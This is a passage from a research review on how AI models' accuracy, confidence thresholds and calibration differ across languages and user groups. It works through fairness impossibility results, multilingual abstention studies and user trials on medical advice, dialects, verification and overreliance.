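Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. How much more depends on the order in which one counts the two losses. On average, the eight models answered 49.2% of the questions about Britain in English and 11.2% of those about Nigeria in Yorùbá, a difference of 38 points. One can get from the higher figure to the lower one by changing the country first or the language first:

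| Order of the changes | Loss from the country | Loss from the language |
|---|---|---|
| Country, then language | 29.1 points (77%) | 8.9 points (23%) |
| Language, then country | 16.3 points (43%) | 21.7 points (57%) |
| Average of both orders | 22.7 points (60%) | 15.3 points (40%) |

The average is a fair summary because the losses multiply. In English, accuracy on Nigeria is 41% of accuracy on Britain, and asking about Britain in Yorùbá keeps 56% of the English accuracy. Accuracy on Nigeria in Yorùbá should therefore be 0.41 × 0.56 = 23% of accuracy on Britain in English, which matches the actual figures of 11.2% and 49.2%. Missing knowledge can thus account for about three fifths of this gap and language for about two fifths. The prompts contained no biographies, so stated identity can't account for any of it, though a question in Yorùbá may reveal something about who is asking.

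Question difficulty, as measured in English, can account for 9–46% of Grimbly's gap in confidence. The rest could come from weaker confidence or from questions that become harder in translation, but the data are not enough to separate the two.

Unequal treatment accounts for all of the differences in accuracy between biographies, since the questions were identical. For one user, it lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by 26 points but GPT-4's by less than 1. Its share of the gap between real groups also depends on how often an assistant has such details about its users. If one in ten questions from less educated Iranian users came with a biography like the one in the test, and the other nine gave no hint of who was asking, Claude's accuracy for them would fall by an average of 2.6 points. The proportion of questions with such details would be higher for assistants that remember them. Neither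 Weeber and colleagues nor Tonneau and colleagues tested education or nationality, so their results do not show whether a newer model would lose as much accuracy for the same user.

The largest measured gaps in current models therefore come mostly from questions that are harder for the model. These gaps still count against the assistant if difficulty is judged by how hard the questions are for people. Closing them requires new data or a search tool, and the conflicts between the criteria will remain until a developer supplies one or the other.

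## How large the conflict is in practice and whether better models shrink it

Researchers have begun to measure how much a developer gives up on one criterion by holding another equal across groups. The most detailed figures come from software that classifies requests, a simpler task than answering factual questions.

Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. For each request, the model assigned a probability to each of 59 things the user might want, such as setting an alarm or playing music. If the highest probability was at least 0.9, the request counted as answered automatically. Otherwise it went to a person, so abstention here makes the user wait, whereas an assistant that withholds a fact may leave the user with no answer.

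OpenAI's model correctly recognized a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. But its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response. The same thing happened across the whole test:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Share answered in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
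| Share answered in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Error rate among answers in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest error rate among answers in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

A common threshold therefore kept truthfulness fairly similar across languages but left the share of requests answered very unequal. Part of this gap arises because the models are less accurate outside English, so a calibrated model should be less confident there. But when Yao and colleagues recalculated the figures as if 75% of answers were right in every language, the share answered in English was still 7–9 points above the average for the other languages. When a model got a request right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 9–12 points more often on average.

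A calibration check would not have revealed that, on OpenAI's interface, the share of questions answered was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language.

Most of the non-English requests were translations from English, and awkward wording might have lowered the models' confidence. Yao and colleagues therefore also used 622 requests by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. When a model got both versions of a request right, the English translation passed the threshold 25–33 points more often than the original.

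### Separate thresholds and translation

A single threshold can be too strict for one language and too lax for another, so one remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. Yao and colleagues used half of the requests to find the threshold that allowed 5% errors in each language, then applied these thresholds to the other half. The share of requests answered was still 17–19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. On Microsoft's interface, for example, it was 81% in English and 63% on average in the others.

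Separate thresholds cannot remove this difference, because they change only which requests the software answers. They do not improve the model's accuracy or its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the two weaknesses that limited Grimbly's models in African languages. They also do not fully equalize truthfulness. The error rate averaged about 5% on the second half of the requests but exceeded 5% in roughly half of the individual trials.

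Translating every request into English first was more effective. At the common threshold of 0.9, the share of Javanese requests that OpenAI's interface answered rose from 27% to 57%, almost the same as for English. With separate thresholds and a 5% error target, English's lead fell to 6.7 points on Microsoft's interface and 10.8 on Perplexity's. On OpenAI's, it fell from 17.3 points to 13.7, which could be due to chance. After translation, Khmer had the lowest share answered on all three interfaces.

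Translation helps when a model understands English better than the user's language, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested got most questions about Nigerian statistics wrong even in English, so a perfect translation from Yorùbá would still leave most of them without a correct answer.

Yao and colleagues also tested an older, smaller classifier that its maker had trained on this task in all the languages. Among requests that it got right in both languages, English led by only 1.8 points, so its users got more equal shares of answers than users of the commercial interfaces did. But the classifier was wrong on up to 13.9% of the requests it answered in a language, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial interfaces.

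### Thresholds fitted in English

Developers often have many labeled examples in English and few in other languages, so they may set a threshold in English and use it for every language. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested this practice in *XDecideBench*, a benchmark of eleven models that, like those above, choose among fixed options. The benchmark covers 122 languages in total, but the threshold test used twelve languages and two tasks.

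In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a threshold set to allow 5% errors in English, the six models that could be assessed had error rates of 2.3–5.1% in English but 7.8–12.4% in German and French. Error rates were higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have much less text on the web. The worst model averaged 22.4% across these four languages.

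On the other task, classifying voice-assistant requests, error rates mostly stayed close to 5%, but the models answered fewer requests in some languages. One model, Jev, answered 47% of requests in English and 11% in Swahili. The same rule for setting a threshold thus gave some users less reliable answers on one task and fewer answers on the other. A developer who tested only truthfulness would have missed the gap in the share of requests answered, and one who tested only that share might have missed the gap in reliability.

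### Confident mistakes

The finding that abstention can widen gaps between groups goes back to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, which examined five image and text datasets. On a sentence-comparison task, accuracy without abstention was 65% for the worst-served group and 77% for the next worst. When the model answered only the half of all cases it was most confident about, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20.

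In a task of recognizing hair colour from photographs, abstention even lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. This can happen when a model relies on a clue that is usually reliable but fails for one group. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about patients whose fluid has not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence answers but not these confident mistakes.

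An assistant could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a question about tenancy is about American law. If most of its users are American, the assumption is usually right and the assistant may be highly confident. A tenant in Lagos would then get a wrong answer that no reasonable confidence threshold would block.

### An error limit for every group

A developer can instead promise that the error rate among answers will stay below a limit in every group. Salem and colleagues (July 2026) do this with a sample of graded answers from each group. For each possible threshold, their method counts the errors among the answers above it and calculates the highest true error rate that is statistically plausible given that count. It accepts the threshold only if this rate is below the limit, which was 10% in their tests.

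Guaranteeing truthfulness for each group led models to answer far fewer questions. On science questions, one small model answered 85% with a single threshold for everyone and 48% with the new method. Another fell from 70% to 48%. Salem and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty, as measured by the model's own confidence, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much is lost when guarantees cover many groups. They don't estimate what speakers of different languages would lose.

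Much of the loss comes from the method's allowance for bad luck in the sample, which kept error rates among the answers given at about 2%, far below the limit of 10%. If the model's true error rate were 10%, it would make no errors on n marked answers with probability 0.9ⁿ. To rule that rate out with 95% confidence, 0.9ⁿ must be below 0.05, which takes 29 error-free answers. The method also requires 95% confidence that the limits hold for all groups at once, so it divides the 5% chance of failure equally among them. With five groups, each needs 44 error-free answers, and with 100 groups, each needs 73. A single error in a group's sample raises the number it needs.

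The strict mathematical guarantee holds only for a version that splits the marked answers into separate portions for different levels of grouping. The version Salem and colleagues used in their main tests has a small additional risk of exceeding the limit. The share of questions answered was up to 5.5 points lower with the strict version.

In return, the groups get protection that a limit on the average cannot give. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold using an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. One model exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and the other in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial.

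### Allowing small differences

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but a developer might accept a difference of a few percentage points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that this makes the conflict much milder than people think. They considered three measures, which for an assistant correspond to truthfulness, the share of right answers withheld and the share of wrong answers asserted. When they allowed each measure to differ by up to 5 points between groups, they could satisfy all three for groups whose base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

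They then searched five real datasets, on subjects such as school examinations, loans and diabetes, for selections of people that satisfied all three conditions. They tried 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, and only 3 had no solution. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. No solution existed for a German examination in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Racial groups in American survey data on travel times differed by up to 21 points, but solutions existed because their base rates were closer to 50%, ranging from 49% to 69%.

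However, the search used each person's actual outcome, so it shows only that a suitable selection exists. A model might not be able to find it without knowing the outcomes. Some of the solutions would also be of little practical use. In the diabetes data, where 90% of women and 45% of men were positive cases, the conditions could hold only if the system selected 5–10% of the patients. An assistant that was equally selective would leave at least 90% of questions unanswered.

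The two-group example shows what a tolerance of 5 points can mean for an assistant. Although accuracy differs by 18 points between the groups, the assistant can meet all three conditions if it answers 53 of group A's 80 easy questions, all 40 of group B's easy questions and 5 of group B's hard ones:

| | A, threshold of 0.9 | B, threshold of 0.9 | A, within 5 points | B, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
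| Questions answered | 80 | 40 | 53 | 45 |
| Truthfulness | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Right answers withheld | 12% | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| Wrong answers asserted | 29% | 6% | 19% | 14% |

Group A loses about 26 right answers, while group B gains 2 or 3 right answers and as many wrong ones. The design passes the test, but it is close to levelling down. The tolerance is also larger than it looks, because if answers are truthful 95% of the time for group A and 90% for group B, an answer to group B is twice as likely to be false.

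Tolerances help most when accuracy already differs little between groups. They make the conflict unimportant for a medical examination on which an assistant scores 97% in one language and 95% in another. A tolerance of 5 points would do little about the 29-point gap in accuracy between English-language questions about British statistics and those about Nigerian statistics.

### Equal error rates in the decision

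Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, which is a different reason for optimism, and they worked out exactly when this is possible. Suppose an assistant answers when its confidence is at least T. A given pattern of answering and withholding can come from calibrated confidence if, in each group, at least a fraction T of the answers given are right and less than a fraction T of the withheld answers would have been right. The developer can then set the confidence for each group's given answers to their actual accuracy, and do the same for its withheld answers.

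This reconciliation worked in the two-group example with a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.9 it fails unless the assistant answers nothing. Even if the assistant answers only group A's easy questions, it asserts 0.32% of that group's wrong answers for every 1% of the right ones. To equalize error rates, it must do the same in group B, where 1% of the right answers is 0.68 per 100 questions and 0.32% of the wrong ones is about 0.10. Only 87% of the answers given to group B would then be right, so a calibrated assistant could not report a confidence of 0.9 or more for all of them. The reconciliation therefore fails when users need very reliable answers, for example about doses of medicine.

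Reich and Vijaykumar note that better information makes a solution more likely to exist. Their example is a lender that wants to approve applicants who will be able to pay their bills. The model uses survey data on people's finances and backgrounds, and the lender approves only those applicants who score above about 0.9.

| Share of reliable payers approved | More educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
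| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Calibrated score with equal shares approved | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Most accurate score without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Equalizing the two groups' approval rates among applicants who would have repaid raised the lender's losses by only 3%. But the rate for more educated applicants who would have repaid fell by almost 7 percentage points, so this moved approvals from one group to the other. Approval rates among applicants who would not have repaid still differed between the groups (30% and 34%).

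Removing sensitive data harmed both groups. A developer might likewise do harm by hiding a question's language from the system that estimates an assistant's confidence, if the language helps predict which answers are wrong. Letting a user's background change the answer itself is a separate matter, and it made Claude 3 Opus less accurate for some users in the tests with biographies.

### Partly right answers

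The theorems assume that every answer is either right or wrong, but a long answer can be partly right. Elzayn and Goldin constructed a case with partly right answers in which calibration and balance are compatible, even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect.

For example, suppose an expert grades each of an assistant's answers from 0 to 100, and every grade is equally common overall. The assistant can tell only whether an answer's grade is in the upper or lower half of the scale, so it predicts 75 or 25. Two groups of equal size use the assistant. Group A receives 90% of the answers in the upper half, and group B receives 90% of those in the lower half. Within each half, the grades are spread the same way for both groups.

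The predictions are calibrated within groups, because answers with a predicted grade of 75 have an average grade of 75 in both groups. They are also balanced, because every answer with an actual grade of, say, 60 gets a prediction of 75 in either group. Yet the average grade is 70 for group A and 30 for group B. If answers could only be right or wrong, calibration, balance and unequal averages could not occur together without perfect prediction.

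However, the example depends on a sharp jump in the prediction, from 25 for an answer graded 49 to 75 for one graded 51. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if the proportion of answers that go to group A steadily rises or steadily falls as the grade increases, and if the average prediction changes by no more than the grade does. Both conditions seem plausible for ordinary assistants, since imperfect predictions tend to be less extreme than the outcomes. A developer can also split a long answer into separate claims, each true or false, and the original theorem then applies to the claims.

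Partial credit may thus ease the conflict in particular cases, but it also means that a more accurate prediction can increase total unfairness. In the accounting identity, that total depends on the squared error when outcomes are right or wrong, but when outcomes are graded it depends on whether the largest errors occur at the grades where one group is most common.

### The many uses of an assistant

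Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a developer cannot make a general-purpose language model satisfy even one demanding fairness criterion in all its uses. A lender's model makes one kind of prediction about one population, but a chatbot helps people all over the world with job applications, medical questions and software, and the groups and outcomes that matter differ from one use to the next.

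They add that developers cannot make a language model ignore sensitive traits, as lenders sometimes try to do by deleting a column of data, because traits are part of the meaning of ordinary text. If a story says that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin removes the explanation for her easy trip. Models can also guess people's age, location and gender from what they write. Finally, fairness does not carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. An assistant that translates a question, searches for documents and then writes an answer combines several systems that may each work less well for some groups.

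Some of these objections are weaker for factual accuracy than for other kinds of fairness. An answer about a fertility rate is right or wrong regardless of what the user will do with it, so a developer can compare accuracy, calibration and truthfulness across chosen groups on a chosen set of questions. But the results may not hold for other questions. Claude Opus 5 did far better on African culture than on African statistics, so the gap between two groups of users depends heavily on what they ask.

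The number of combinations also makes a general guarantee impractical. Fifty languages, 4 levels of schooling and 20 subjects make 4,000 groups to test. In Yao and colleagues' study, 300 marked requests per language were enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% in 55–63% of trials on two interfaces and in 11% on the third. At 300 answers per group, a developer would need 1.2 million marked answers and still fail to certify many groups. Dividing people more finely can also reveal larger gaps. Bell and colleagues prove that the largest difference in base rates never shrinks when a developer splits groups by a further trait.

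Anthis and colleagues still recommend evaluations for specific contexts, clearer standards of responsibility and the use of AI to run more tests. Their argument doesn't support the idea that the conflict is mild, because it implies that even a developer who has decided which criterion comes first may fail to meet it everywhere.

### What an improvement does to the conflict

Better models might eventually remove a conflict that exists only because accuracy differs between groups and confidence is imperfect. In Elzayn and Goldin's identity, total unfairness is the squared error multiplied by the difference in group share. A better risk score does not change who reoffends, so the difference in group share stays the same and any reduction in squared error reduces total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin gave their models of the COMPAS data more information about each defendant, total unfairness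 fell as the error fell.

Improving an assistant changes both factors, because the base rate is the assistant's own accuracy. The next table shows two ways to improve the assistant in the two-group example. In the first, its accuracy and confidence on hard questions rise from 0.5 to 0.9 for both groups. In the second, it becomes perfect on easy questions and stays the same on hard ones.

| | Original | Better on hard questions | Perfect on easy questions |
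|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A and B | 86% and 68% | 94% and 92% | 90% and 70% |
| Squared error | 0.1285 | 0.0645 | 0.1000 |
| Difference in group share | 0.254 | 0.077 | 0.313 |
| Total unfairness | 0.0327 | 0.0050 | 0.0313 |
| Gap in confidence on right answers | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.159 |

Improving the answers to hard questions cuts the total by about 85%. The squared error halves, and the difference in group share falls even more because group B asks most of the hard questions. Perfecting the answers to easy questions cuts the total by only about 4%. The squared error falls by a fifth, but group A asks most of the easy questions and benefits more, which almost cancels the gain. Perfecting the easy answers also widens the gap in confidence on right answers.

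The choice of improvement also affects which questions the assistant answers. With a threshold of 0.85, the original assistant answers 80% of group A's questions and 40% of group B's. After the improvement on hard questions, it answers every question, with a truthfulness of 94% for group A and 92% for group B. After the improvement on easy questions, its answers are always right, but it still refuses 60% of group B's questions.

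Even the better of the two improvements leaves users with much less warning of a mistake. The assistant now reports 0.9 or 0.95 confidence for every answer, so the average confidence of its few mistakes has risen from 0.56 to 0.92. The conflict between the criteria is smaller because the groups are almost equally accurate, not because confidence has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

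Improving a model can also create a conflict. Suppose that each group asked 40 easy and 60 hard questions. The assistant would be 68% accurate for each, and calibration and balance would both hold. If new training data then made 40 of group A's hard questions easy, the assistant's accuracy for that group would rise to 86%. The average squared error would fall from 0.169 to 0.1285 and nobody would be worse off, but the total unfairness would rise from zero to 0.0327.

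A third possibility is that better models remove the same proportion of errors for every group. Group A starts with 14 wrong answers per 100 and group B with 32. If a new model halves both numbers, they fall to 7 and 16, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. Group B still gets more than twice as many wrong answers as group A, so this counts as progress towards equality only if one compares differences rather than ratios. Either way, a smaller difference in accuracy eases the conflict between calibration and balance.

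### Evidence from current models

Šuppa and Kopčan found something close to this third pattern. They took three open models specially trained to choose among options and compared them with the general models they were built from. The special training raised accuracy by 7.6–18.2 points, depending on the model and language. On new test data, the gain was 4.8 points larger in the four languages with little web text than in six languages with a lot of it. But the starting models made more mistakes in those four languages, and the training removed a similar share of errors in both groups of languages. Reading the starting models' answers in a different way reduced the extra gain in the four languages to 2.7 points and weakened the evidence that the shares were similar.

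That comparison concerns the effect of special training, so successive generations of large assistants may behave differently. Results from the three interfaces in the study by Yao and colleagues suggest that a more accurate model does not always have a smaller gap. OpenAI's model classified 78% of English requests correctly and an average of 74% in the other languages. Microsoft's model was more accurate both in English (88%) and in the other languages (80%), but its gap was twice as large. With separate thresholds, the share of requests answered was higher in English by about the same amount on both interfaces.

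A model's rank in English is also an unreliable guide to its quality in other languages. Šuppa and Kopčan took the model that scored best in English on each of several tests and compared it with other models in other languages. Another model did significantly better in 56 of 232 combinations of test and language. Microsoft's model was the best at reading comprehension in English but came seventh in Burmese, far behind Jev. A developer who chose the newest model because of its English results could leave Burmese speakers with worse answers than before.

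On questions about national statistics, the gaps were widest for the strongest models. In English, models scored an average of 29 points higher on questions about Britain than on questions about Nigeria, but for the three strongest models the gap was at least 37 points. Those three got at most 29% of the Nigerian questions right and made at least twice as many errors about Nigeria as about Britain, so their gap was wider than average both as a difference in accuracy and as a ratio of errors. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol was almost perfect on rheumatology questions in both Spanish and English, which leaves almost no room for a conflict.

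These results are compatible if accuracy improves at different times for different groups. The gap grows while a model learns the facts one group asks about, and it closes only when the model also learns the other group's. Both steps seem to have happened for medical examinations in Spanish and English, but the second has barely begun for Nigerian statistics. If models reached 95% accuracy on British statistics and stayed at 29% on Nigerian ones, the gap would grow to 66 points. The conflict between calibration and balance would also grow, unless the models' confidence became a much better indicator of mistakes.

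## Whether equally accurate answers help users equally

An assistant can be equally accurate for two groups and still help one of them more. Benchmarks supply a complete question and grade the reply, but a real user has to describe the problem and then decide whether to believe the answer. Several research teams have tested how well people do both.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten invented cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search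 engines and trusted websites.

When the models received the full cases directly, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

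GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases on its own but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and only 7 of those 16 added more symptoms later. Participants also overlooked good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

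Bean and colleagues report their main results for all participants together, so these results show that an accurate model can fail to help the public, but not which users it helps least. A supplement breaks the results down by sex and tests whether schooling, English fluency or experience with language models affected them.

### The same tasks in two dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of users. Participants tried to complete customer-service tasks, such as returning an order to an imaginary shop, by writing to an agent (a model that can take actions) based on GPT-4o. An attempt succeeded if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the required information. Each participant received four tasks from the same set of 18, so differences in task difficulty can't explain a large gap between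 groups.

In the United States, the team recruited white speakers of Standard American English and black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| Tasks completed | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8 points |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12 points |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 19 points |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11 points |

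The difference remained significant after the team controlled for age, schooling, AI experience, frequency of AI use and task difficulty. The figure for the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English is the least certain, because it comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18–34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those in the United States.

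The same model was less useful to one group. Because participants wrote their own messages, it is unclear from the study whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or the two groups gave it different information.

Developers often test agents with simulated users, which are language models playing customers, and such tests could easily miss this gap. Across difficulty levels, the success rate with simulated users differed from the rate with real people by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did.

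### Who catches a wrong answer

Users also differ in how well they spot mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. They could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, not the question.

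The next table converts the study's estimates into the change in the odds of a right final answer when a user scores one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on each trait.

| Trait | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 times | 0.7 times |
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | No significant effect | 1.5 times |
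| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 times | 2.5 times |

Knowing about chatbots helped people reject false answers without significantly affecting how often they accepted true ones. Trust made people more likely to accept both true and false answers. The result for familiarity is more surprising, because prior knowledge should make errors easier to notice. But participants rated their own familiarity, and the team had chosen questions on which many websites are misleading. People who only think they know a subject may be easier to mislead than people who are aware that they don't know it.

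Yazan and colleagues measured trust and chatbot knowledge after the questions, so being misled may have influenced the ratings. If the pattern is real, an assistant that is equally accurate for both groups can help one group more when its accuracy is high and the other more when it is low. Suppose trusting users accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, while sceptical users accept 70% and 40%. With the earlier payoffs (1 point gained for accepting a right answer, 3 lost for accepting a wrong one), trusting users gain 57 points and sceptical users 51 if 90 of 100 answers are right. If only 70 are right, trusting users lose 9 points while sceptical users gain 13.

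Developers can also influence whether users accept wrong answers. A warm style with emojis and friendly phrases roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong.

### Gains by schooling and skill

People who know less should probably gain more from an equally accurate assistant, because they have more to learn from it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this with 1,174 Argentine adults. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered follow-up questions about the same problem without the assistant.

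Scores below are in standard deviations above the average for people with less schooling who never had the assistant:

| | Less schooling | More schooling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, no assistant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with assistant | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up, never had assistant | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, had assistant earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the main task, the assistant closed three quarters of the gap between people with more and less schooling, and the remaining gap of 0.14 was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit disappeared once people had to work alone, and the apparent narrowing of the gap in the follow-up could be due to chance. Both groups sent about three messages on average, but people with more schooling gave more specific instructions. People with less schooling were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's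 text into their answer unchanged.

How people used the assistant mattered more for what they retained than for the work they handed in. Among people who asked for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task did as well on it as those who spent longer. In the follow-up, those who had spent little time scored 0.07 standard deviations above people who had asked for little help and spent little time, while those who had spent longer scored 0.73 above that same group. Participants chose how to work, so the comparison does not prove that effort caused the difference.

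Help from an assistant can reduce what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without the tutor. A developer who measured helpfulness only while students had the tutor would have wrongly concluded that they had learned more.

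Weaker users often gain more from AI assistance, but not always. Cruces and colleagues summarize a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems that novice or less skilled agents solved per hour by 30–34%, but had little effect for the most experienced. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped those who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly. One difference is that a support agent handles many similar problems, while an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business.

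*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that skill in using AI mattered more than prior knowledge for how much students gained from ChatGPT. The study asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Students who used only ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final test, compared with 48% for those who used other resources. Neither grades nor earlier test scores significantly predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but skill in prompting it and checking its answers did. Novices gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill.

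The evidence is weaker than the trial's design suggests. More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20, compared with 9), and the paper describes the measure of AI skill as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. Anand and Idan also gave some novices a list of topics to study in order. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for other novices using ChatGPT, and their scores varied less. The difference was only weakly significant, but such a list may be an easy way to help people who don't know what to ask.

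### Success in everyday use

Anthropic's records cover far more people than any trial but measure success less directly. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess one million of its own conversations from November 2025. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 70% of tasks whose prompts took less than a high-school education to understand and 66% of those that took a college education.

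These figures describe the schooling a task requires, not the user's own. A professor's request for a recipe counts as a simple task. Comparisons between places also do not settle whether educated users fare better. Success was lower in countries where people wrote more sophisticated prompts, but higher in American states where they did. The pattern among states disappeared after the team controlled for other differences. People also choose what to ask, and those who expect to succeed may attempt harder tasks.

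In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users by experience. In February 2026, people who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate, as judged by Claude, about 5 points higher than newer users. The advantage was about 3 points when both groups did the same kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country. Practice may explain this, but people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before they counted as experienced. Claude's judgement is also a weak test of truthfulness, since it could easily count a conversation as successful if neither it nor the user noticed a false figure.

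### Accuracy as a stand-in for helpfulness

Bean and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy predicts how much it helps users. They gave the three models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their ten cases, then compared the scores with how well participants had done using the same model on the same case. Exam scores and participants' results were largely uncorrelated. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

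Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of helpfulness. Equally accurate answers can help people with less schooling more, as in Argentina, or help speakers of a dialect less. Accuracy still matters, because users can't learn the right answer from an assistant that doesn't have it.

When an assistant does have the answers, a developer may help a group more by improving the conversation than by improving accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time when users describe their problem fully, and never right otherwise. Group A's members describe the problem fully 90% of the time and accept 90% of right answers, while for group B both figures are 70%. Group A ends up with the right answer 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) and group B 47%. Making the assistant always right when the description is full would raise group B's figure only to 49%. Asking follow-up questions until group B's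 descriptions were as complete as group A's would raise it to 60%.

### Whether stated confidence reaches users equally

Calibrated confidence could help people decide which answers to accept, but only if they see it and interpret it as intended. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that models rarely state their confidence unless asked. Readers tend to trust an answer with no stated confidence even more than one that expresses certainty.

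The team recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Each person answered in both languages, so differences between groups of speakers can't explain why someone relied on a model more in one language than in the other.

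The next table combines their choices with a separate test of how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used confident wording:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance that a confident answer was wrong and readers relied on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

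The last row multiplies the first two, so it assumes that people would rely on exam answers as they relied on geography answers. Even if confident answers had been wrong only as often in Japanese as in English, the estimate for Japanese would have been 8.9%, because readers relied more on the Japanese answers. French readers were more cautious, which offset part of the higher error rate in French.

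GPT-4o's answers expressed doubt more often in Japanese, with weak phrases in 59% of them. But participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than its frequency suggests. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers read the most certain answers as less certain than other speakers did. The two results are compatible because Terranova and colleagues measured how sure the model seemed, while the other study measured whether people would rely on it.

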